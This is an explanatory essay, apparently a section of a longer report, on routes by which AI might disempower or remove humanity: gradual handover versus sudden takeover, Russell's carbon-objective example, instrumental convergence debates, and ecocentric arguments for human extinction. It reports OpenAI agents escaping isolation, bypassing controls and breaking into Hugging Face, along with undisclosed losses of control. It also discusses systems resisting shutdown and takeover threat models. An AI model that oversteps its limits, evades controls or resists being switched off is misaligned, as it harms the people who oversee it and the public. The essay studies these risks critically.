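A ministry that gradually lets AI write its budget is much harder to prosecute. Officials approve every step, and no outsider has lost any data. Nobody can easily say when the problem began, and the government that ought to investigate made the decisions itself. California is also suing over public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. People who had lost their say in government might feel that this described their situation, but a court would probably struggle to find anyone who had broken the law.

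Gathering evidence would also be harder. METR, which tests AI models and employs two of the investigators, says that people investigating such incidents should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. Most of the important records of the break-in cover a short period. An inquiry into how a tax office became dependent on AI might have to cover ten years of small decisions, and some of the people who made the early ones would have left.

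Sudden events can also go unnoticed. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, and it accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Slow harm sometimes reaches a court, as Robodebt did. In both Australia and California, an identifiable victim seems to have mattered more than the speed of the harm.

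The break-in is much better evidence for a sudden loss of control than for a gradual handover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. The agents showed that they could escape isolation and attack together, but not that a government would hand them authority or that they would use it to rule.

### Which route do researchers think is likelier?

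In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 135 researchers on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Among the 75 who replied, the median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five scenarios: Bostrom's sudden takeover, Christiano's whimper, Christiano's bang, war, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for "other scenarios" was 20%.

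The researchers disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. But 69% said they had come to think Bostrom's scenario less likely since they started working in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that many may have begun to expect some other disaster to happen first.

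The survey predates ChatGPT and the paper that named gradual disempowerment. It also probably understates how much delegation matters, because respondents had to exclude from the "whimper" scenario any case that ended in the "bang" scenario or in Bostrom's takeover. A future like AI 2027, in which people hand over power years before a takeover, would have counted as sudden.

More recent writers still disagree. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues treated the slow route as a serious danger in its own right, while Davidson was much more worried about misaligned AI. In February 2026, Bengio's report found that expert opinion on active loss of control still varied greatly.

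Much of the disagreement is about speed. Christiano thought in 2019 that a sudden takeover by a single system was probably not how AI would fail, but he said he would think it more likely if AI improved fast enough. Governments and companies need time to install AI, retrain their staff and rebuild their routines. If AI went from useful to overwhelming within a year, the danger would come mainly from inside a laboratory, before most ministries had handed over much. If the same progress took 15 years, ministries could have handed over nearly everything by the time an AI system was able to take control by force.

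## Why might an optimising system decide to remove people?

An AI system that gains control, whether slowly or suddenly, still needs a reason to get rid of people. The best-known environmental example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) asked what would happen if a superintelligent system "given the job of restoring carbon dioxide concentrations to preindustrial levels" concluded that the solution was to reduce the human population to zero.

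In *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Wells reports that Russell extended the example on BBC Radio 4. Russell said that if people forbade the system to kill, it might persuade them to have fewer children and reach the same result later.

An optimising system might decide to remove people without hating them. Russell criticises what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In a conversation for the Carnegie Council, Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved.

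Russell also gave the real example of Google's image software, which once labelled a human being as a gorilla. Its developers had designed it to make as few mistakes as possible, so that mistake counted as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. With about 20,000 categories of object, there are some 400 million possible confusions, and nobody has written down how bad each one is.

### Two ways to get to zero

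The world's emissions equal the number of people multiplied by the average emissions per person. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026. The United Nations projected a population of 8.3 billion for July, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). That makes about 4.6 tonnes per person, or 5.2 tonnes with deforestation and other changes in land use.

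Total emissions fall to zero if there are no people, or if people stop emitting. An objective that counts only emissions scores both outcomes the same, so the system would pick whichever was quicker, cheaper or more certain. In the race ending of AI 2027, an AI kills most people within hours. An AI that capable might find it easier to remove people than to replace every power station, while a system too weak to do so would do better to build solar panels. Clean energy is already a real alternative, since CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil emissions.

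As energy gets cleaner, removing people reduces emissions by less. If each person emits 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a million fewer people would cut annual emissions by 4.6 million tonnes, but at 0.1 tonnes each the cut would be only 100,000 tonnes. If people took more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in, a smaller population would make the system's score worse.

Russell's imaginary system has to undo past emissions, which is harder than stopping new ones. Carbon dioxide has reached 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level, so the system has to lower it by about 150 parts per million. Each part per million weighs roughly 7.8 billion tonnes, so the excess is about 1,170 billion tonnes, or 27 years of emissions at today's rate. If everyone vanished tomorrow, the oceans, plants and rocks would need many thousands of years to absorb all of it.

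A system designed to lower carbon dioxide quickly would need machines that remove it from the air, and people to build and repair those machines until robots could do the work. Extinction is therefore a less obvious solution than the example suggests. But once the machines could be maintained without people, the system would again treat people only as a source of emissions.

### What does a person's carbon cost?

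The result changes if the objective gives people's lives some value. *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), official guidance from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 at €350. At that rate, the average person's fossil emissions do about €1,600 of damage a year. If the welfare of future generations counts as much as that of people alive today, the rate rises to €1,000 a tonne and the damage to €4,600. Umweltbundesamt describes its rates as approximate.

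Governments put a much higher value on a year of life. For many years, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should offer has generally accepted those that cost £20,000 per extra year of healthy life, and often more expensive ones. That is around €23,000, which is 14 times the damage from a year of average emissions at the lower German rate and five times at the higher one. The £20,000 figure probably understates the value of a year of life, because it reflects what the health service can afford.

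On these figures, removing people costs about €5,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide saved. Heat pumps and solar farms can save a tonne for a small fraction of that. Even if the system had no other way to cut emissions, it would keep the average person as long as it valued their life at more than about €4.40 a day.

Someone who flies everywhere by private jet might emit 100 tonnes a year and do €35,000 of damage. A crude system that compared only the damage with the value of a year of life would decide that the world was better off without this person. A better system would also consider grounding the jet, which would prevent most of the emissions without killing the passenger.

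The objective has to include what is good about people's lives as well as what harms them. Much of the damage in the German figure is harm to human welfare, so a system told only to minimise that damage could do so by removing the people who would suffer it. The system in Russell's example removes people because its objective gives their lives no value. It would reach a different answer if it valued their lives roughly as governments do.

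### Can an extra rule fix the objective?

Anyone who noticed the problem in time would probably add a rule. Several obvious ones do not work.

| Added rule | What the system could still do |
|---|---|
| Never kill anyone | Persuade people to stop having children |
| Make average welfare as high as possible | Remove people whose welfare is below average |
| Keep the population below a limit | Remove everyone, since zero is below any limit |
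| Keep the population above a minimum | Keep enough people alive in cold, crowded dormitories |
| Weigh everyone's total welfare against emissions | Cut emissions in other ways, if welfare has enough weight |

A ban on killing slows the system down. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. The ban might fail sooner if it did not cover closing hospitals.

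A system built to maximise average welfare could raise the average by removing the least happy people. Suppose five people have welfare scores of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, an average of 6. Without the two unhappiest, the average rises to 8, and with only the happiest person left it reaches 9. Averaging over whole lives, including those of the dead, would count an early death against the system. But the system could still raise the average by preventing the birth of anyone it expected to be less happy than average.

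A target for emissions per resident worked in the imaginary city because everyone there emitted the same amount. If half the residents emitted 2 tonnes and half emitted 8, the average would still be 5, but the city could bring it down to 2 by driving out the heavier emitters.

Giving welfare enough weight protects people from removal, but someone must still decide how much is enough. Adding up welfare can also favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that is doing well. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people have very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly for the real world. He suggests this is why people in stories use their third wish to undo the first two. He would rather build systems that stay unsure what people want and let people switch them off.

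### Omission, rivalry and condemnation

In Russell's example, the objective omits people. A system could also remove people because they obstruct it or use resources it needs. This rivalry could arise even with an objective unrelated to the environment, such as calculating the digits of pi. Or a system could condemn people morally and judge that their absence would be good in itself.

If everyone stopped emitting carbon, a system whose only goal was to cut emissions would no longer have a reason to remove people. A system competing with people for resources would still have reason to take the land under their houses and to stop them from switching it off. A system that judged people harmful because they crowd out other species might also still have reason to remove them. That judgement depends on the moral premise that the good of nature outweighs the good of human lives, which a carbon calculation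 cannot establish.

People could prevent omission by giving themselves enough weight in the system's objective. Rivalry is harder to rule out, because a system might value people a little but value what it could do without them more.

### Would most systems want people out of the way?

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue many of the same instrumental goals even if their final goals were very different, an idea called the instrumental convergence thesis. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so people cannot assume that an intelligent system will be kind.

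Power over resources and people would be useful to an AI system managing the climate, because machines that remove carbon dioxide need electricity and land, and people might shut the system down before it finished. Russell argues that "we can always just switch them off" makes no more sense than planning to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves, because the system would anticipate the attempt.

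In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test how far the instrumental convergence thesis holds. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, gives her random desires, and asks which choices they would favour. Sia would not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to her. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail.

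Gallow found only three general tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that keep her desires as they are. She tends to favour having more choices because a larger set is more likely to include the thing she wants most. If she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, so she waits 80% of the time.

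He doubts that any of this makes Sia likely to wipe out humanity. The success of an attack would depend on how people responded, so attacking could leave a lot to chance. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, because agents constantly force decisions on one another. Her clearest motive would be to protect her desires, which people might try to change, but people might also help her satisfy them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) goes further and argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

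Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Another of his results is less comforting. If Sia has three options and random desires, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one. If one of the three is exterminating humanity, nobody should build her. With 20 options, the guaranteed minimum drops to about one in 500,000, so the figure depends heavily on how the options are divided. Gallow concludes that people need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have, and that they cannot do this by reasoning alone.

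Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis often conflate claims of different strength. It is fairly easy to show that power would help with many goals, harder to show that many agents will pursue it, and much harder to show that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. As an example, Thorstad says he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

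Thorstad also criticises the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The argument is based on counting the ways that rewards could be assigned to outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or enter a room where it has several further options. Shutdown is only one outcome, so most ways of assigning the rewards put the best one somewhere in the room and therefore favour staying on.

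Thorstad's first objection is that an agent might want to stay on for some other reason than disempowering people, such as saving the whales. Counting outcomes can also produce odd results. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour.

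Developers also do not assign rewards at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. The opposite values are just as easy to write down, but that does not make it luck that he lacks them. He thinks the values of a superintelligent system with reasonably good training would likewise be far from random.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results. He proves that, under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. He calls this a "grain of truth" in the thesis.

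He also proves that it is often impossible to tell which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. In the first position, an agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will prefer the first position, while an agent that only wants to bring one about will prefer the second, because the first would give it just an 11% chance.

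These difficulties mostly disappear when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects such power to tempt agents with nearly any goal, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to pursue it. The thesis is much less useful for prediction in a world where many powers compete and none can hope to dominate.

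Handing government to AI gradually could make the thesis more relevant, because a system that already runs a country's budget, police and power stations may have a real chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent gains power by taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's choice of toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. They compete for power only when they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Tarsney is also unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, though he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

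Gallow and Tarsney ask what to expect from a system whose goals are unknown. Their results are less useful for a climate system, because people would at least know the goal they had given it. If that goal counts only emissions, no general theorem is needed to see that people are an obstacle to it. Thorstad's doubt that a modern system would pursue such a goal single-mindedly is more relevant.

### Wouldn't a capable system know what people meant?

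A system clever enough to exterminate humanity should understand, as any adult does, that a government asking for less carbon dioxide wants its citizens to survive. Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist, raised this objection to Russell's example in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She found it strange to imagine a machine with more general wisdom than any human but no common sense. She argued that an AI's goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, within human society, and that its values and social judgement would restrain how it pursued those goals. She believed, but could not prove, that general intelligence cannot be separated from apparent human shortcomings such as emotions and biases, even in machines.

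Mitchell also predicted that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", which now looks far too long. But the models that make her forecast look wrong give some support to the rest of her argument, because they picked up a lot of common sense from human writing while learning everything else.

Thorstad tried a similar example of Russell's on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. In the example, a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm, a purpose the instruction had not stated.

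Knowing what someone meant is different from acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what Parliament intended by a rule and still sell clients a way round it. GPT-4o was also answering a question in a chat, where it lost nothing by refusing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why they were meant to be kept off the internet, but they bypassed the controls anyway.

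However, developers have changed how they give AI its goals, and this weakens Russell's example more than the model's polite answer does. Many of the classic failures come from very simple systems with a single formula for success. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, and then from people's judgements of their answers. A person judging a climate plan can reject one that kills everybody, even if no programmer thought to forbid it.

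People's judgements are also an imperfect objective. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study often approved of conversations that risked misleading them, and a system that learns from approval may learn to please people who have not understood its plan. But humanity's survival is much harder to overlook when judging a whole plan than when writing a formula for tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Russell and Thorstad disagree about what happens as systems become more capable. Russell argued in the 2020 conversation that a smarter machine with the wrong objective does more harm. Chess programs have never tried to bribe the referee, he said, because they are not clever enough to think of it. Thorstad expects systems trained in a wider range of situations to misread their goals less often. Both could be right, since a more capable system may make fewer mistakes about what people want but do much more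 damage through those that remain.

The climate example is now a weak prediction about a language model that receives its task in words. It is still a fair warning about software that searches for the best score on a numerical measure, such as a program that schedules power stations or compares thousands of possible planning rules. Such software cannot take into account what people meant by the task, and it is fairly safe mainly because it controls so little.

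A government could easily use both kinds together. In the imaginary city, a language model might correctly infer that councillors want residents to stay, then pass the detailed work to an optimiser with an emissions target of 1.8 million tonnes. The optimiser would find that fewer homes meant lower emissions. To catch the mistake, the language model or a planner would have to check how the optimiser had reached its target.

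Giving a system a better understanding of what people want helps mainly when its instructions leave something out. It helps less with a rival that wants people's land, since the rival could know exactly how much they want to keep it. It also helps less with a system that condemns humanity for what it has done to other species. That system would know that people want to survive, but would think they were wrong to put their survival first.

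## Does harm to nature justify removing humanity?

A system that condemned people for what they do to other species would need a moral argument as well as an objective. Philosophers and activists have discussed such an argument for decades, mostly without mentioning machines. To get from environmental damage to a world without people, it needs four premises:

1. People do great harm to other living things.
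2. Other living things matter for their own sake.
3. The harm outweighs everything good that people do and experience.
4. Removing people is a permissible way to stop the harm.

People with an anthropocentric view value nature for what it does for people, so they reject the second premise. People with an ecocentric view value species and ecosystems for their own sake, so they accept the second premise but can still reject the third or fourth.

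### The harm is real

Monitored populations of wild vertebrates shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026). This figure averages the changes in separate populations, so it does not mean that 73% of the animals have gone. If a group of 10 tigers falls to 1 and a herd of 1,000 deer falls to 900, the two populations have shrunk by 50% on average, but only 11% of the animals have disappeared.

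People have also crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", according to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*. These are limits on processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, and crossing them raises the risk of abrupt or irreversible change. The scientists who proposed the boundaries wanted to define a safe space for humanity, so even someone who cares only about people has reason to worry.

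No measurement can establish the second premise, that nature has value beyond its use to people, but many people already believe it. Suppose the last person on Earth is dying and can press a button that destroys every remaining forest and whale. Nobody will be left to miss them, so anyone who thinks it would be wrong to press the button accepts the premise. The philosopher Richard Routley used a similar example in 1973.

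### Writers who come close

The American philosopher Paul Taylor (1986) thought other living things would be better off without us. In *Respect for Nature*, he wrote that pollution would stop, forests would recover and the oceans would slowly become clean. He added that if anyone could speak for the rest of life on Earth, they would probably greet the end of the human epoch with a hearty "Good riddance!"

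Taylor was describing who would benefit from humanity's disappearance, not telling anyone to bring it about. According to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor*, he believed that every individual organism, including each human, has equal inherent worth. On that view, a person's life counts just as much as a wren's.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children so that humanity disappears. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". The first issue of its newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991), carries a disclaimer disowning anyone who tries to cause human extinction by force. Les Knight, who produced the newsletter, also told volunteers that killing people is immoral and would not work. He estimated that a disease would have had to kill more than 260,000 people a day just to stop the population growing.

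The South African philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion more formally in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015). He argues that people have a duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm, and that humans are such a species, so people should not have children. He calls the duty "presumptive", meaning that a good enough reason can override it, but he thinks such reasons are very rare.

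Most of Benatar's evidence concerns cruelty and killing, though he also discusses pollution and extinctions. He counts more than 63 billion land animals that people slaughter for food each year, and estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his argument implies only that people should not have children themselves, not that they should kill anyone or stop others from having children. He also thinks most existing lives are worth continuing.

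Todd May, another American philosopher, is less certain. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), he suggests that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. The world would lose art, science and a kind of wonder that few if any other animals can feel. But people are destroying ecosystems and breeding many millions of farm animals for lives of misery, and May sees no reason to expect them to stop.

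He asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. Unless animals matter far less than people, he reasons, art and science cannot justify the suffering people inflict on animals either.

May does not apply this to people already alive, because they would suffer and have a lot to lose by dying, while people who are never born lose nothing. Like the other three, he does not call for killing. An AI system that took all its ethics from these writers might well conclude that people should have fewer children or none, but it would not find an argument for extermination in their work.

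### A kind machine and an angry one

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that decides humanity should end, although it fully respects human interests and understands people better than they understand themselves. It finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that people already treat suffering as more urgent than happiness, since they would help someone in pain before cheering up someone who is content. Because nobody can suffer from not existing, the AI concludes that it would be best for all future conscious beings never to exist.

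In Metzinger's account, people would reject the AI's conclusion because evolution has given them an "existence bias", an urge to go on living even when it is not in their interest. That makes the conclusion hard to argue with, because the AI can dismiss any objection as a symptom of the bias. But this bias does not show that life is bad. Parents are biased in favour of their children, yet their good opinion of a child can still be correct.

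Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction and that its claim about suffering may be false. The same AI might help people change their brains to improve their lives. He also notes that anti-natalists, who think it wrong to have children, generally do not demand that anyone be killed. However, he expects people would immediately declare war on such an AI. A system that had aimed only to persuade them might then have to choose between giving up and fighting back.

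The environment plays no part in the AI's reasoning. Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist writer, comes much closer to the popular fear in Merion West's *Could AI Become Angry at Humans for Causing Environmental Destruction?* He expects AI with human-level intelligence to decide quickly that people are not good stewards of the planet. Sceptics reply that a machine has little need for nature. Istvan answers that, like any intelligent person, it would prefer a stable planet full of species and renewable resources to a wasteland.

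That answer gives the AI a practical reason to protect the planet, which doesn't require anger at humans. A machine that wanted renewable resources would care more about some parts of nature than others. It might protect a river that cooled its data centres but have no particular interest in an orchid.

### Does the harm outweigh the good?

May's Shakespeare test weighs animal suffering against art and science, which leaves out most of what people would lose. The good things in most lives are more ordinary, such as friends, meals and children's birthdays. May's later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, does count human happiness. In his Daily Philosophy review, *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd suggests the book's answer may be that the world might be better off without people only if they cannot learn to live more ethically.

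Weighing the good against the harm also requires deciding how much good makes up for a given harm. Benatar doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. Humanity would fare far worse under a standard that required a hundred rescued lives for each murder than under one that required three, and no survey of wildlife could show which standard was right. The third premise therefore depends on a moral choice that somebody has to make, even if a machine does the arithmetic.

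The balance can also change while people are still here. May and Benatar both rely heavily on the suffering of farm animals, and much of their case against humanity would disappear if people stopped eating meat or learned to grow it cheaply without animals. May and Benatar could reply that people have shown little sign of doing this, but that is an objection to how people eat, and a system powerful enough to remove humanity could presumably close the farms instead.

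Concern for animals and concern for nature do not always support the same action. If people vanished, forests would spread and many wild species would recover, which would serve the goals of an ecocentric system. But Metzinger describes wild animals as an "ocean" of creatures whose suffering even a superintelligence could probably not end. If he is right, a system whose goal was to reduce suffering might treat the return of the wilderness as a disaster. Istvan touches on the same conflict between preserving wild species and reducing suffering when he mentions the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has considered whether people should eliminate predators or alter their genes to spare their prey.

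### "Environmental fascism"

Environmental philosophers have argued most fiercely about the fourth premise, that removing people is permissible. The argument began with Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist whose "land ethic", published in 1949, judges actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the whole community of living things. He described people as plain members of this community.

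J. Baird Callicott, the best-known defender of the land ethic, acknowledges that it seems to allow shooting people. Hunters shoot some deer when too many of them threaten a forest, and if people are members of the same community and threaten it far more, the same reasoning seems to apply to them. *The land ethic* quotes the philosopher William Aiken's objection that on this view "massive human diebacks would be good" and people would have a duty to eliminate 90% of their own number.

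The American philosopher Tom Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism" because it would sacrifice any individual, whether a deer or a human being, for the good of the whole. He was not defending people's right to treat nature as they liked. *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan, 1985) calls for an end to commercial animal farming, sport hunting and all use of animals in science.

The critics had some grounds for suspicion, because in 1980 Callicott had written that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, which would mean a few million people worldwide. He later argued that the land ethic adds to older duties and does not replace them, so someone who accepts duties to nature still has to respect human rights, just as someone who becomes a citizen of a country still has duties to their family.

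He offers two rules for cases where these duties conflict. The first gives priority to older and closer communities, so family usually comes before country, and people come before forests. The second gives priority to stronger interests and can overrule the first. Parents should feed their own children before anyone else's, but they should not buy their own children luxuries while the neighbours' children go hungry.

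Callicott applies both rules to logging in the American Northwest, where felling old forests threatened the spotted owl with extinction. The first rule favours the loggers because they are people. But the second rule favours the owls, because they could die out, while the loggers could lose jobs, for which the government can compensate them. Callicott says the loggers would come first if the choice were between felling millions of ancient trees and killing thousands of loggers.

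Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, reports that critics still objected, saying Callicott had rescued the land ethic by borrowing ideas from outside it. They argue that the theory cannot include human rights and still hold that only the whole community matters. Hassan adds that critics could also accuse views like Taylor's, which gives all organisms equal worth, of environmental fascism. The complaint about borrowed ideas may be fair, but it does not strengthen the case for removing people. An ethic that values both ecosystems and individuals may be less tidy than one that values only ecosystems, but it fits much better with what most environmentalists believe.

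Callicott's first rule might protect people less well from a machine. The rule relies on human beings belonging to human families and societies, which have a prior claim on them. An AI system belongs to no family, and it could argue that it has no closer tie to people than to owls. To make it respect human rights, its designers would have to give it a reason that does not depend on being human.

### Killing for the good of the whole

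Human rights are meant to protect people from being killed just because their deaths would lead to a better overall outcome. Suppose a farmer drains a marsh that holds the last colony of a rare frog. The government can fine the farmer, buy the land or send the police to shut off the pumps. It may not shoot the farmer, even if that would be cheaper, because the farmer has a right to life.

Some philosophers do not believe in such rights and judge actions only by their results. They would still have to compare killing the farmer with every other way to save the frogs, and killing him would rarely be the best option. Other people believe that rights can give way in an emergency, for instance if one death would prevent a million. They might allow a killing to prevent an ecological catastrophe, but only if nothing else would prevent it.

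A more promising defence of the fourth premise compares people to attackers, but it doesn't justify killing everyone. Most legal systems let someone use deadly force to protect an innocent victim, and a pig in a slaughterhouse has done nothing wrong. That force normally has to be necessary, though, and aimed at the attacker. Killing everyone to stop the harm that some people do would also kill those who have had no part in slaughtering pigs, such as newborn babies and lifelong vegetarians.

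So far, only humans have killed in nature's name. Hassan describes the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and called himself an "ecofascist". That August, a gunman in El Paso, Texas, wrote that getting rid of enough people would make "our way of life" more sustainable. Both were racists who valued some lives much more than others, and Hassan argues that nothing in an ecocentric ethic supports doing so.

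AI could give far greater power to people who want to kill humans for harming the environment. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways in which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one, terrorists whose motives include revenge for harm to the environment use AI to plan an attack. In another, AI systems seeking materials and fuel decide on their own to kill people, and they consume the rest of the living world as well.

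### Which people do the harm?

People differ enormously in how much they damage nature, but the argument blames humanity as a whole. Suppose ten farmers clear 100 hectares of forest a year, with one clearing 91 hectares and the other nine clearing one each. Removing the nine small farmers would save 9 hectares a year, while halving the large farmer's clearing would save 45.5 hectares without removing anyone.

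In 1991, Knight was asked whether the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement was painting everyone with the same brush, and he replied "Certainly". He compared a resident of an industrial country with someone grazing a goat at the edge of a desert, and wondered whether anyone could say which of them did more damage. The question is reasonable, because goats can do serious harm to dry land, but it needs an answer before anyone condemns both people to the same fate.

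Hassan regards population as a distraction that matters only because it makes overconsumption worse. Kidd likewise notes that the worst abuse of animals and nature happens in rich countries. According to Kidd, May replies that poorer countries are heading the same way. If so, the damage will grow, but the cause will be how people farm, build and travel. Even Taylor blames "modern technology, uncontrolled population growth, and wasteful consumption", all of which people can change.

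### Who would protect everything else?

People are also the only species that deliberately protects other species from extinction. In 1987 only 27 California condors remained, all of them in captivity. Breeding programmes have since raised the number to more than 500. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, as practice for deflecting one that might hit the Earth. A large asteroid impact would threaten condors as much as people, and condors could not prevent it themselves.

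A critic could fairly reply that people caused the condors' troubles and that large asteroids are rare. Governments also have a mixed record of keeping their promises to protect nature. Nearly 90% of the countries in the main global agreement on biodiversity have set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets they have assessed are on track, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Report Finds Growing Global Commitment to Biodiversity Goals* (2026).

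Kidd raises the possibility that people should instead stay to repair some of the damage they have done. A landlord may want a tenant who has wrecked a flat to repair it before leaving. Some repairs to nature could take centuries, and someone would have to look after nuclear waste and old chemical works in the meantime.

This argument gives a reason to keep people only while they are needed for the work. An AI system that could breed condors, clean rivers and deflect asteroids by itself would not need human conservationists. An argument by the British scientist James Lovelock has the same weakness. Lovelock developed Gaia theory, which treats living things, rocks, air and oceans as one system that keeps the Earth fit for life.

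Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his 2019 book *Novacene*, predicts that intelligent machines will soon take over from people as the beings that understand the universe. He does not expect a war, because the sun's heat threatens machines as well as animals, and the machines will want to preserve living things, which help keep the Earth cool.

Lovelock says the machines will need people and the rest of the organic world "initially at least". He expects them to see people roughly as people see plants, and thinks they may display live humans as Kew Gardens in London displays plants. He thinks biological life will eventually end. His argument is also a stronger case for keeping forests and ocean algae than for keeping people, who are currently warming the planet. A machine that accepted his whole argument might preserve the living Earth for a very long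 time and still want far fewer people.

### Less harm comes before no people

Even a strictly ecocentric system would have better options than removing everyone. It could stop the causes of the damage, such as land clearing, overfishing and pollution. *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), from WWF, the conservation organisation that publishes the wildlife figures, focuses on changing energy, food and finance. If that were not enough, the system could favour a smaller population, which would take decades to reach if people simply had fewer children. Human extinction would make sense only if people could not share the planet with other species, however few they were and however they lived.

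The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out, but only by choice. The land ethic does not call for extinction, even as its critics read it. Aiken thought it required eliminating 90% of humanity, which would be an atrocity but would leave about 830 million people. Callicott's comparison of human and bear populations would leave a few million. His more recent version of Leopold's rule allows people to disturb nature, as storms and fires do, if they stay within the normal speed and scale of natural disturbances. Any ethic that treats the loss of a species as bad must also treat the loss of *Homo sapiens* as bad.

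Removing people suddenly would break Callicott's revised rule too. Billions of farm animals would starve or run wild, and unattended dams and chemical plants would fail. Nature would probably recover, as it has from worse damage, but a system meant to protect today's species would probably lose some of them.

The best argument for removing everyone is that a smaller population might grow again and repeat the damage. Kidd mentions this as a problem for anyone who would settle for fewer people. The worry is reasonable if people are in charge, since they cannot bind later generations, but it is much weaker if an AI system is in charge. A system able to remove eight billion people could also stop them from felling forests for as long as it ruled. The more powerful the system, the harder it would be to claim that it had no alternative to killing.

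An ecocentric ruler that spared people could still treat them very badly. Hassan defines ecofascism as the view that governments should restrict people's fundamental rights to the extent that exercising those rights harms the environment. On this definition, ecofascism comes in degrees, from closing off parts of the countryside to forbidding people to have children. He also warns that people who care only about human welfare may end up supporting similar measures, because the longer they put off cutting emissions, the harsher the restrictions they will need to protect themselves.

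## Do today's AI models favour nature over people?

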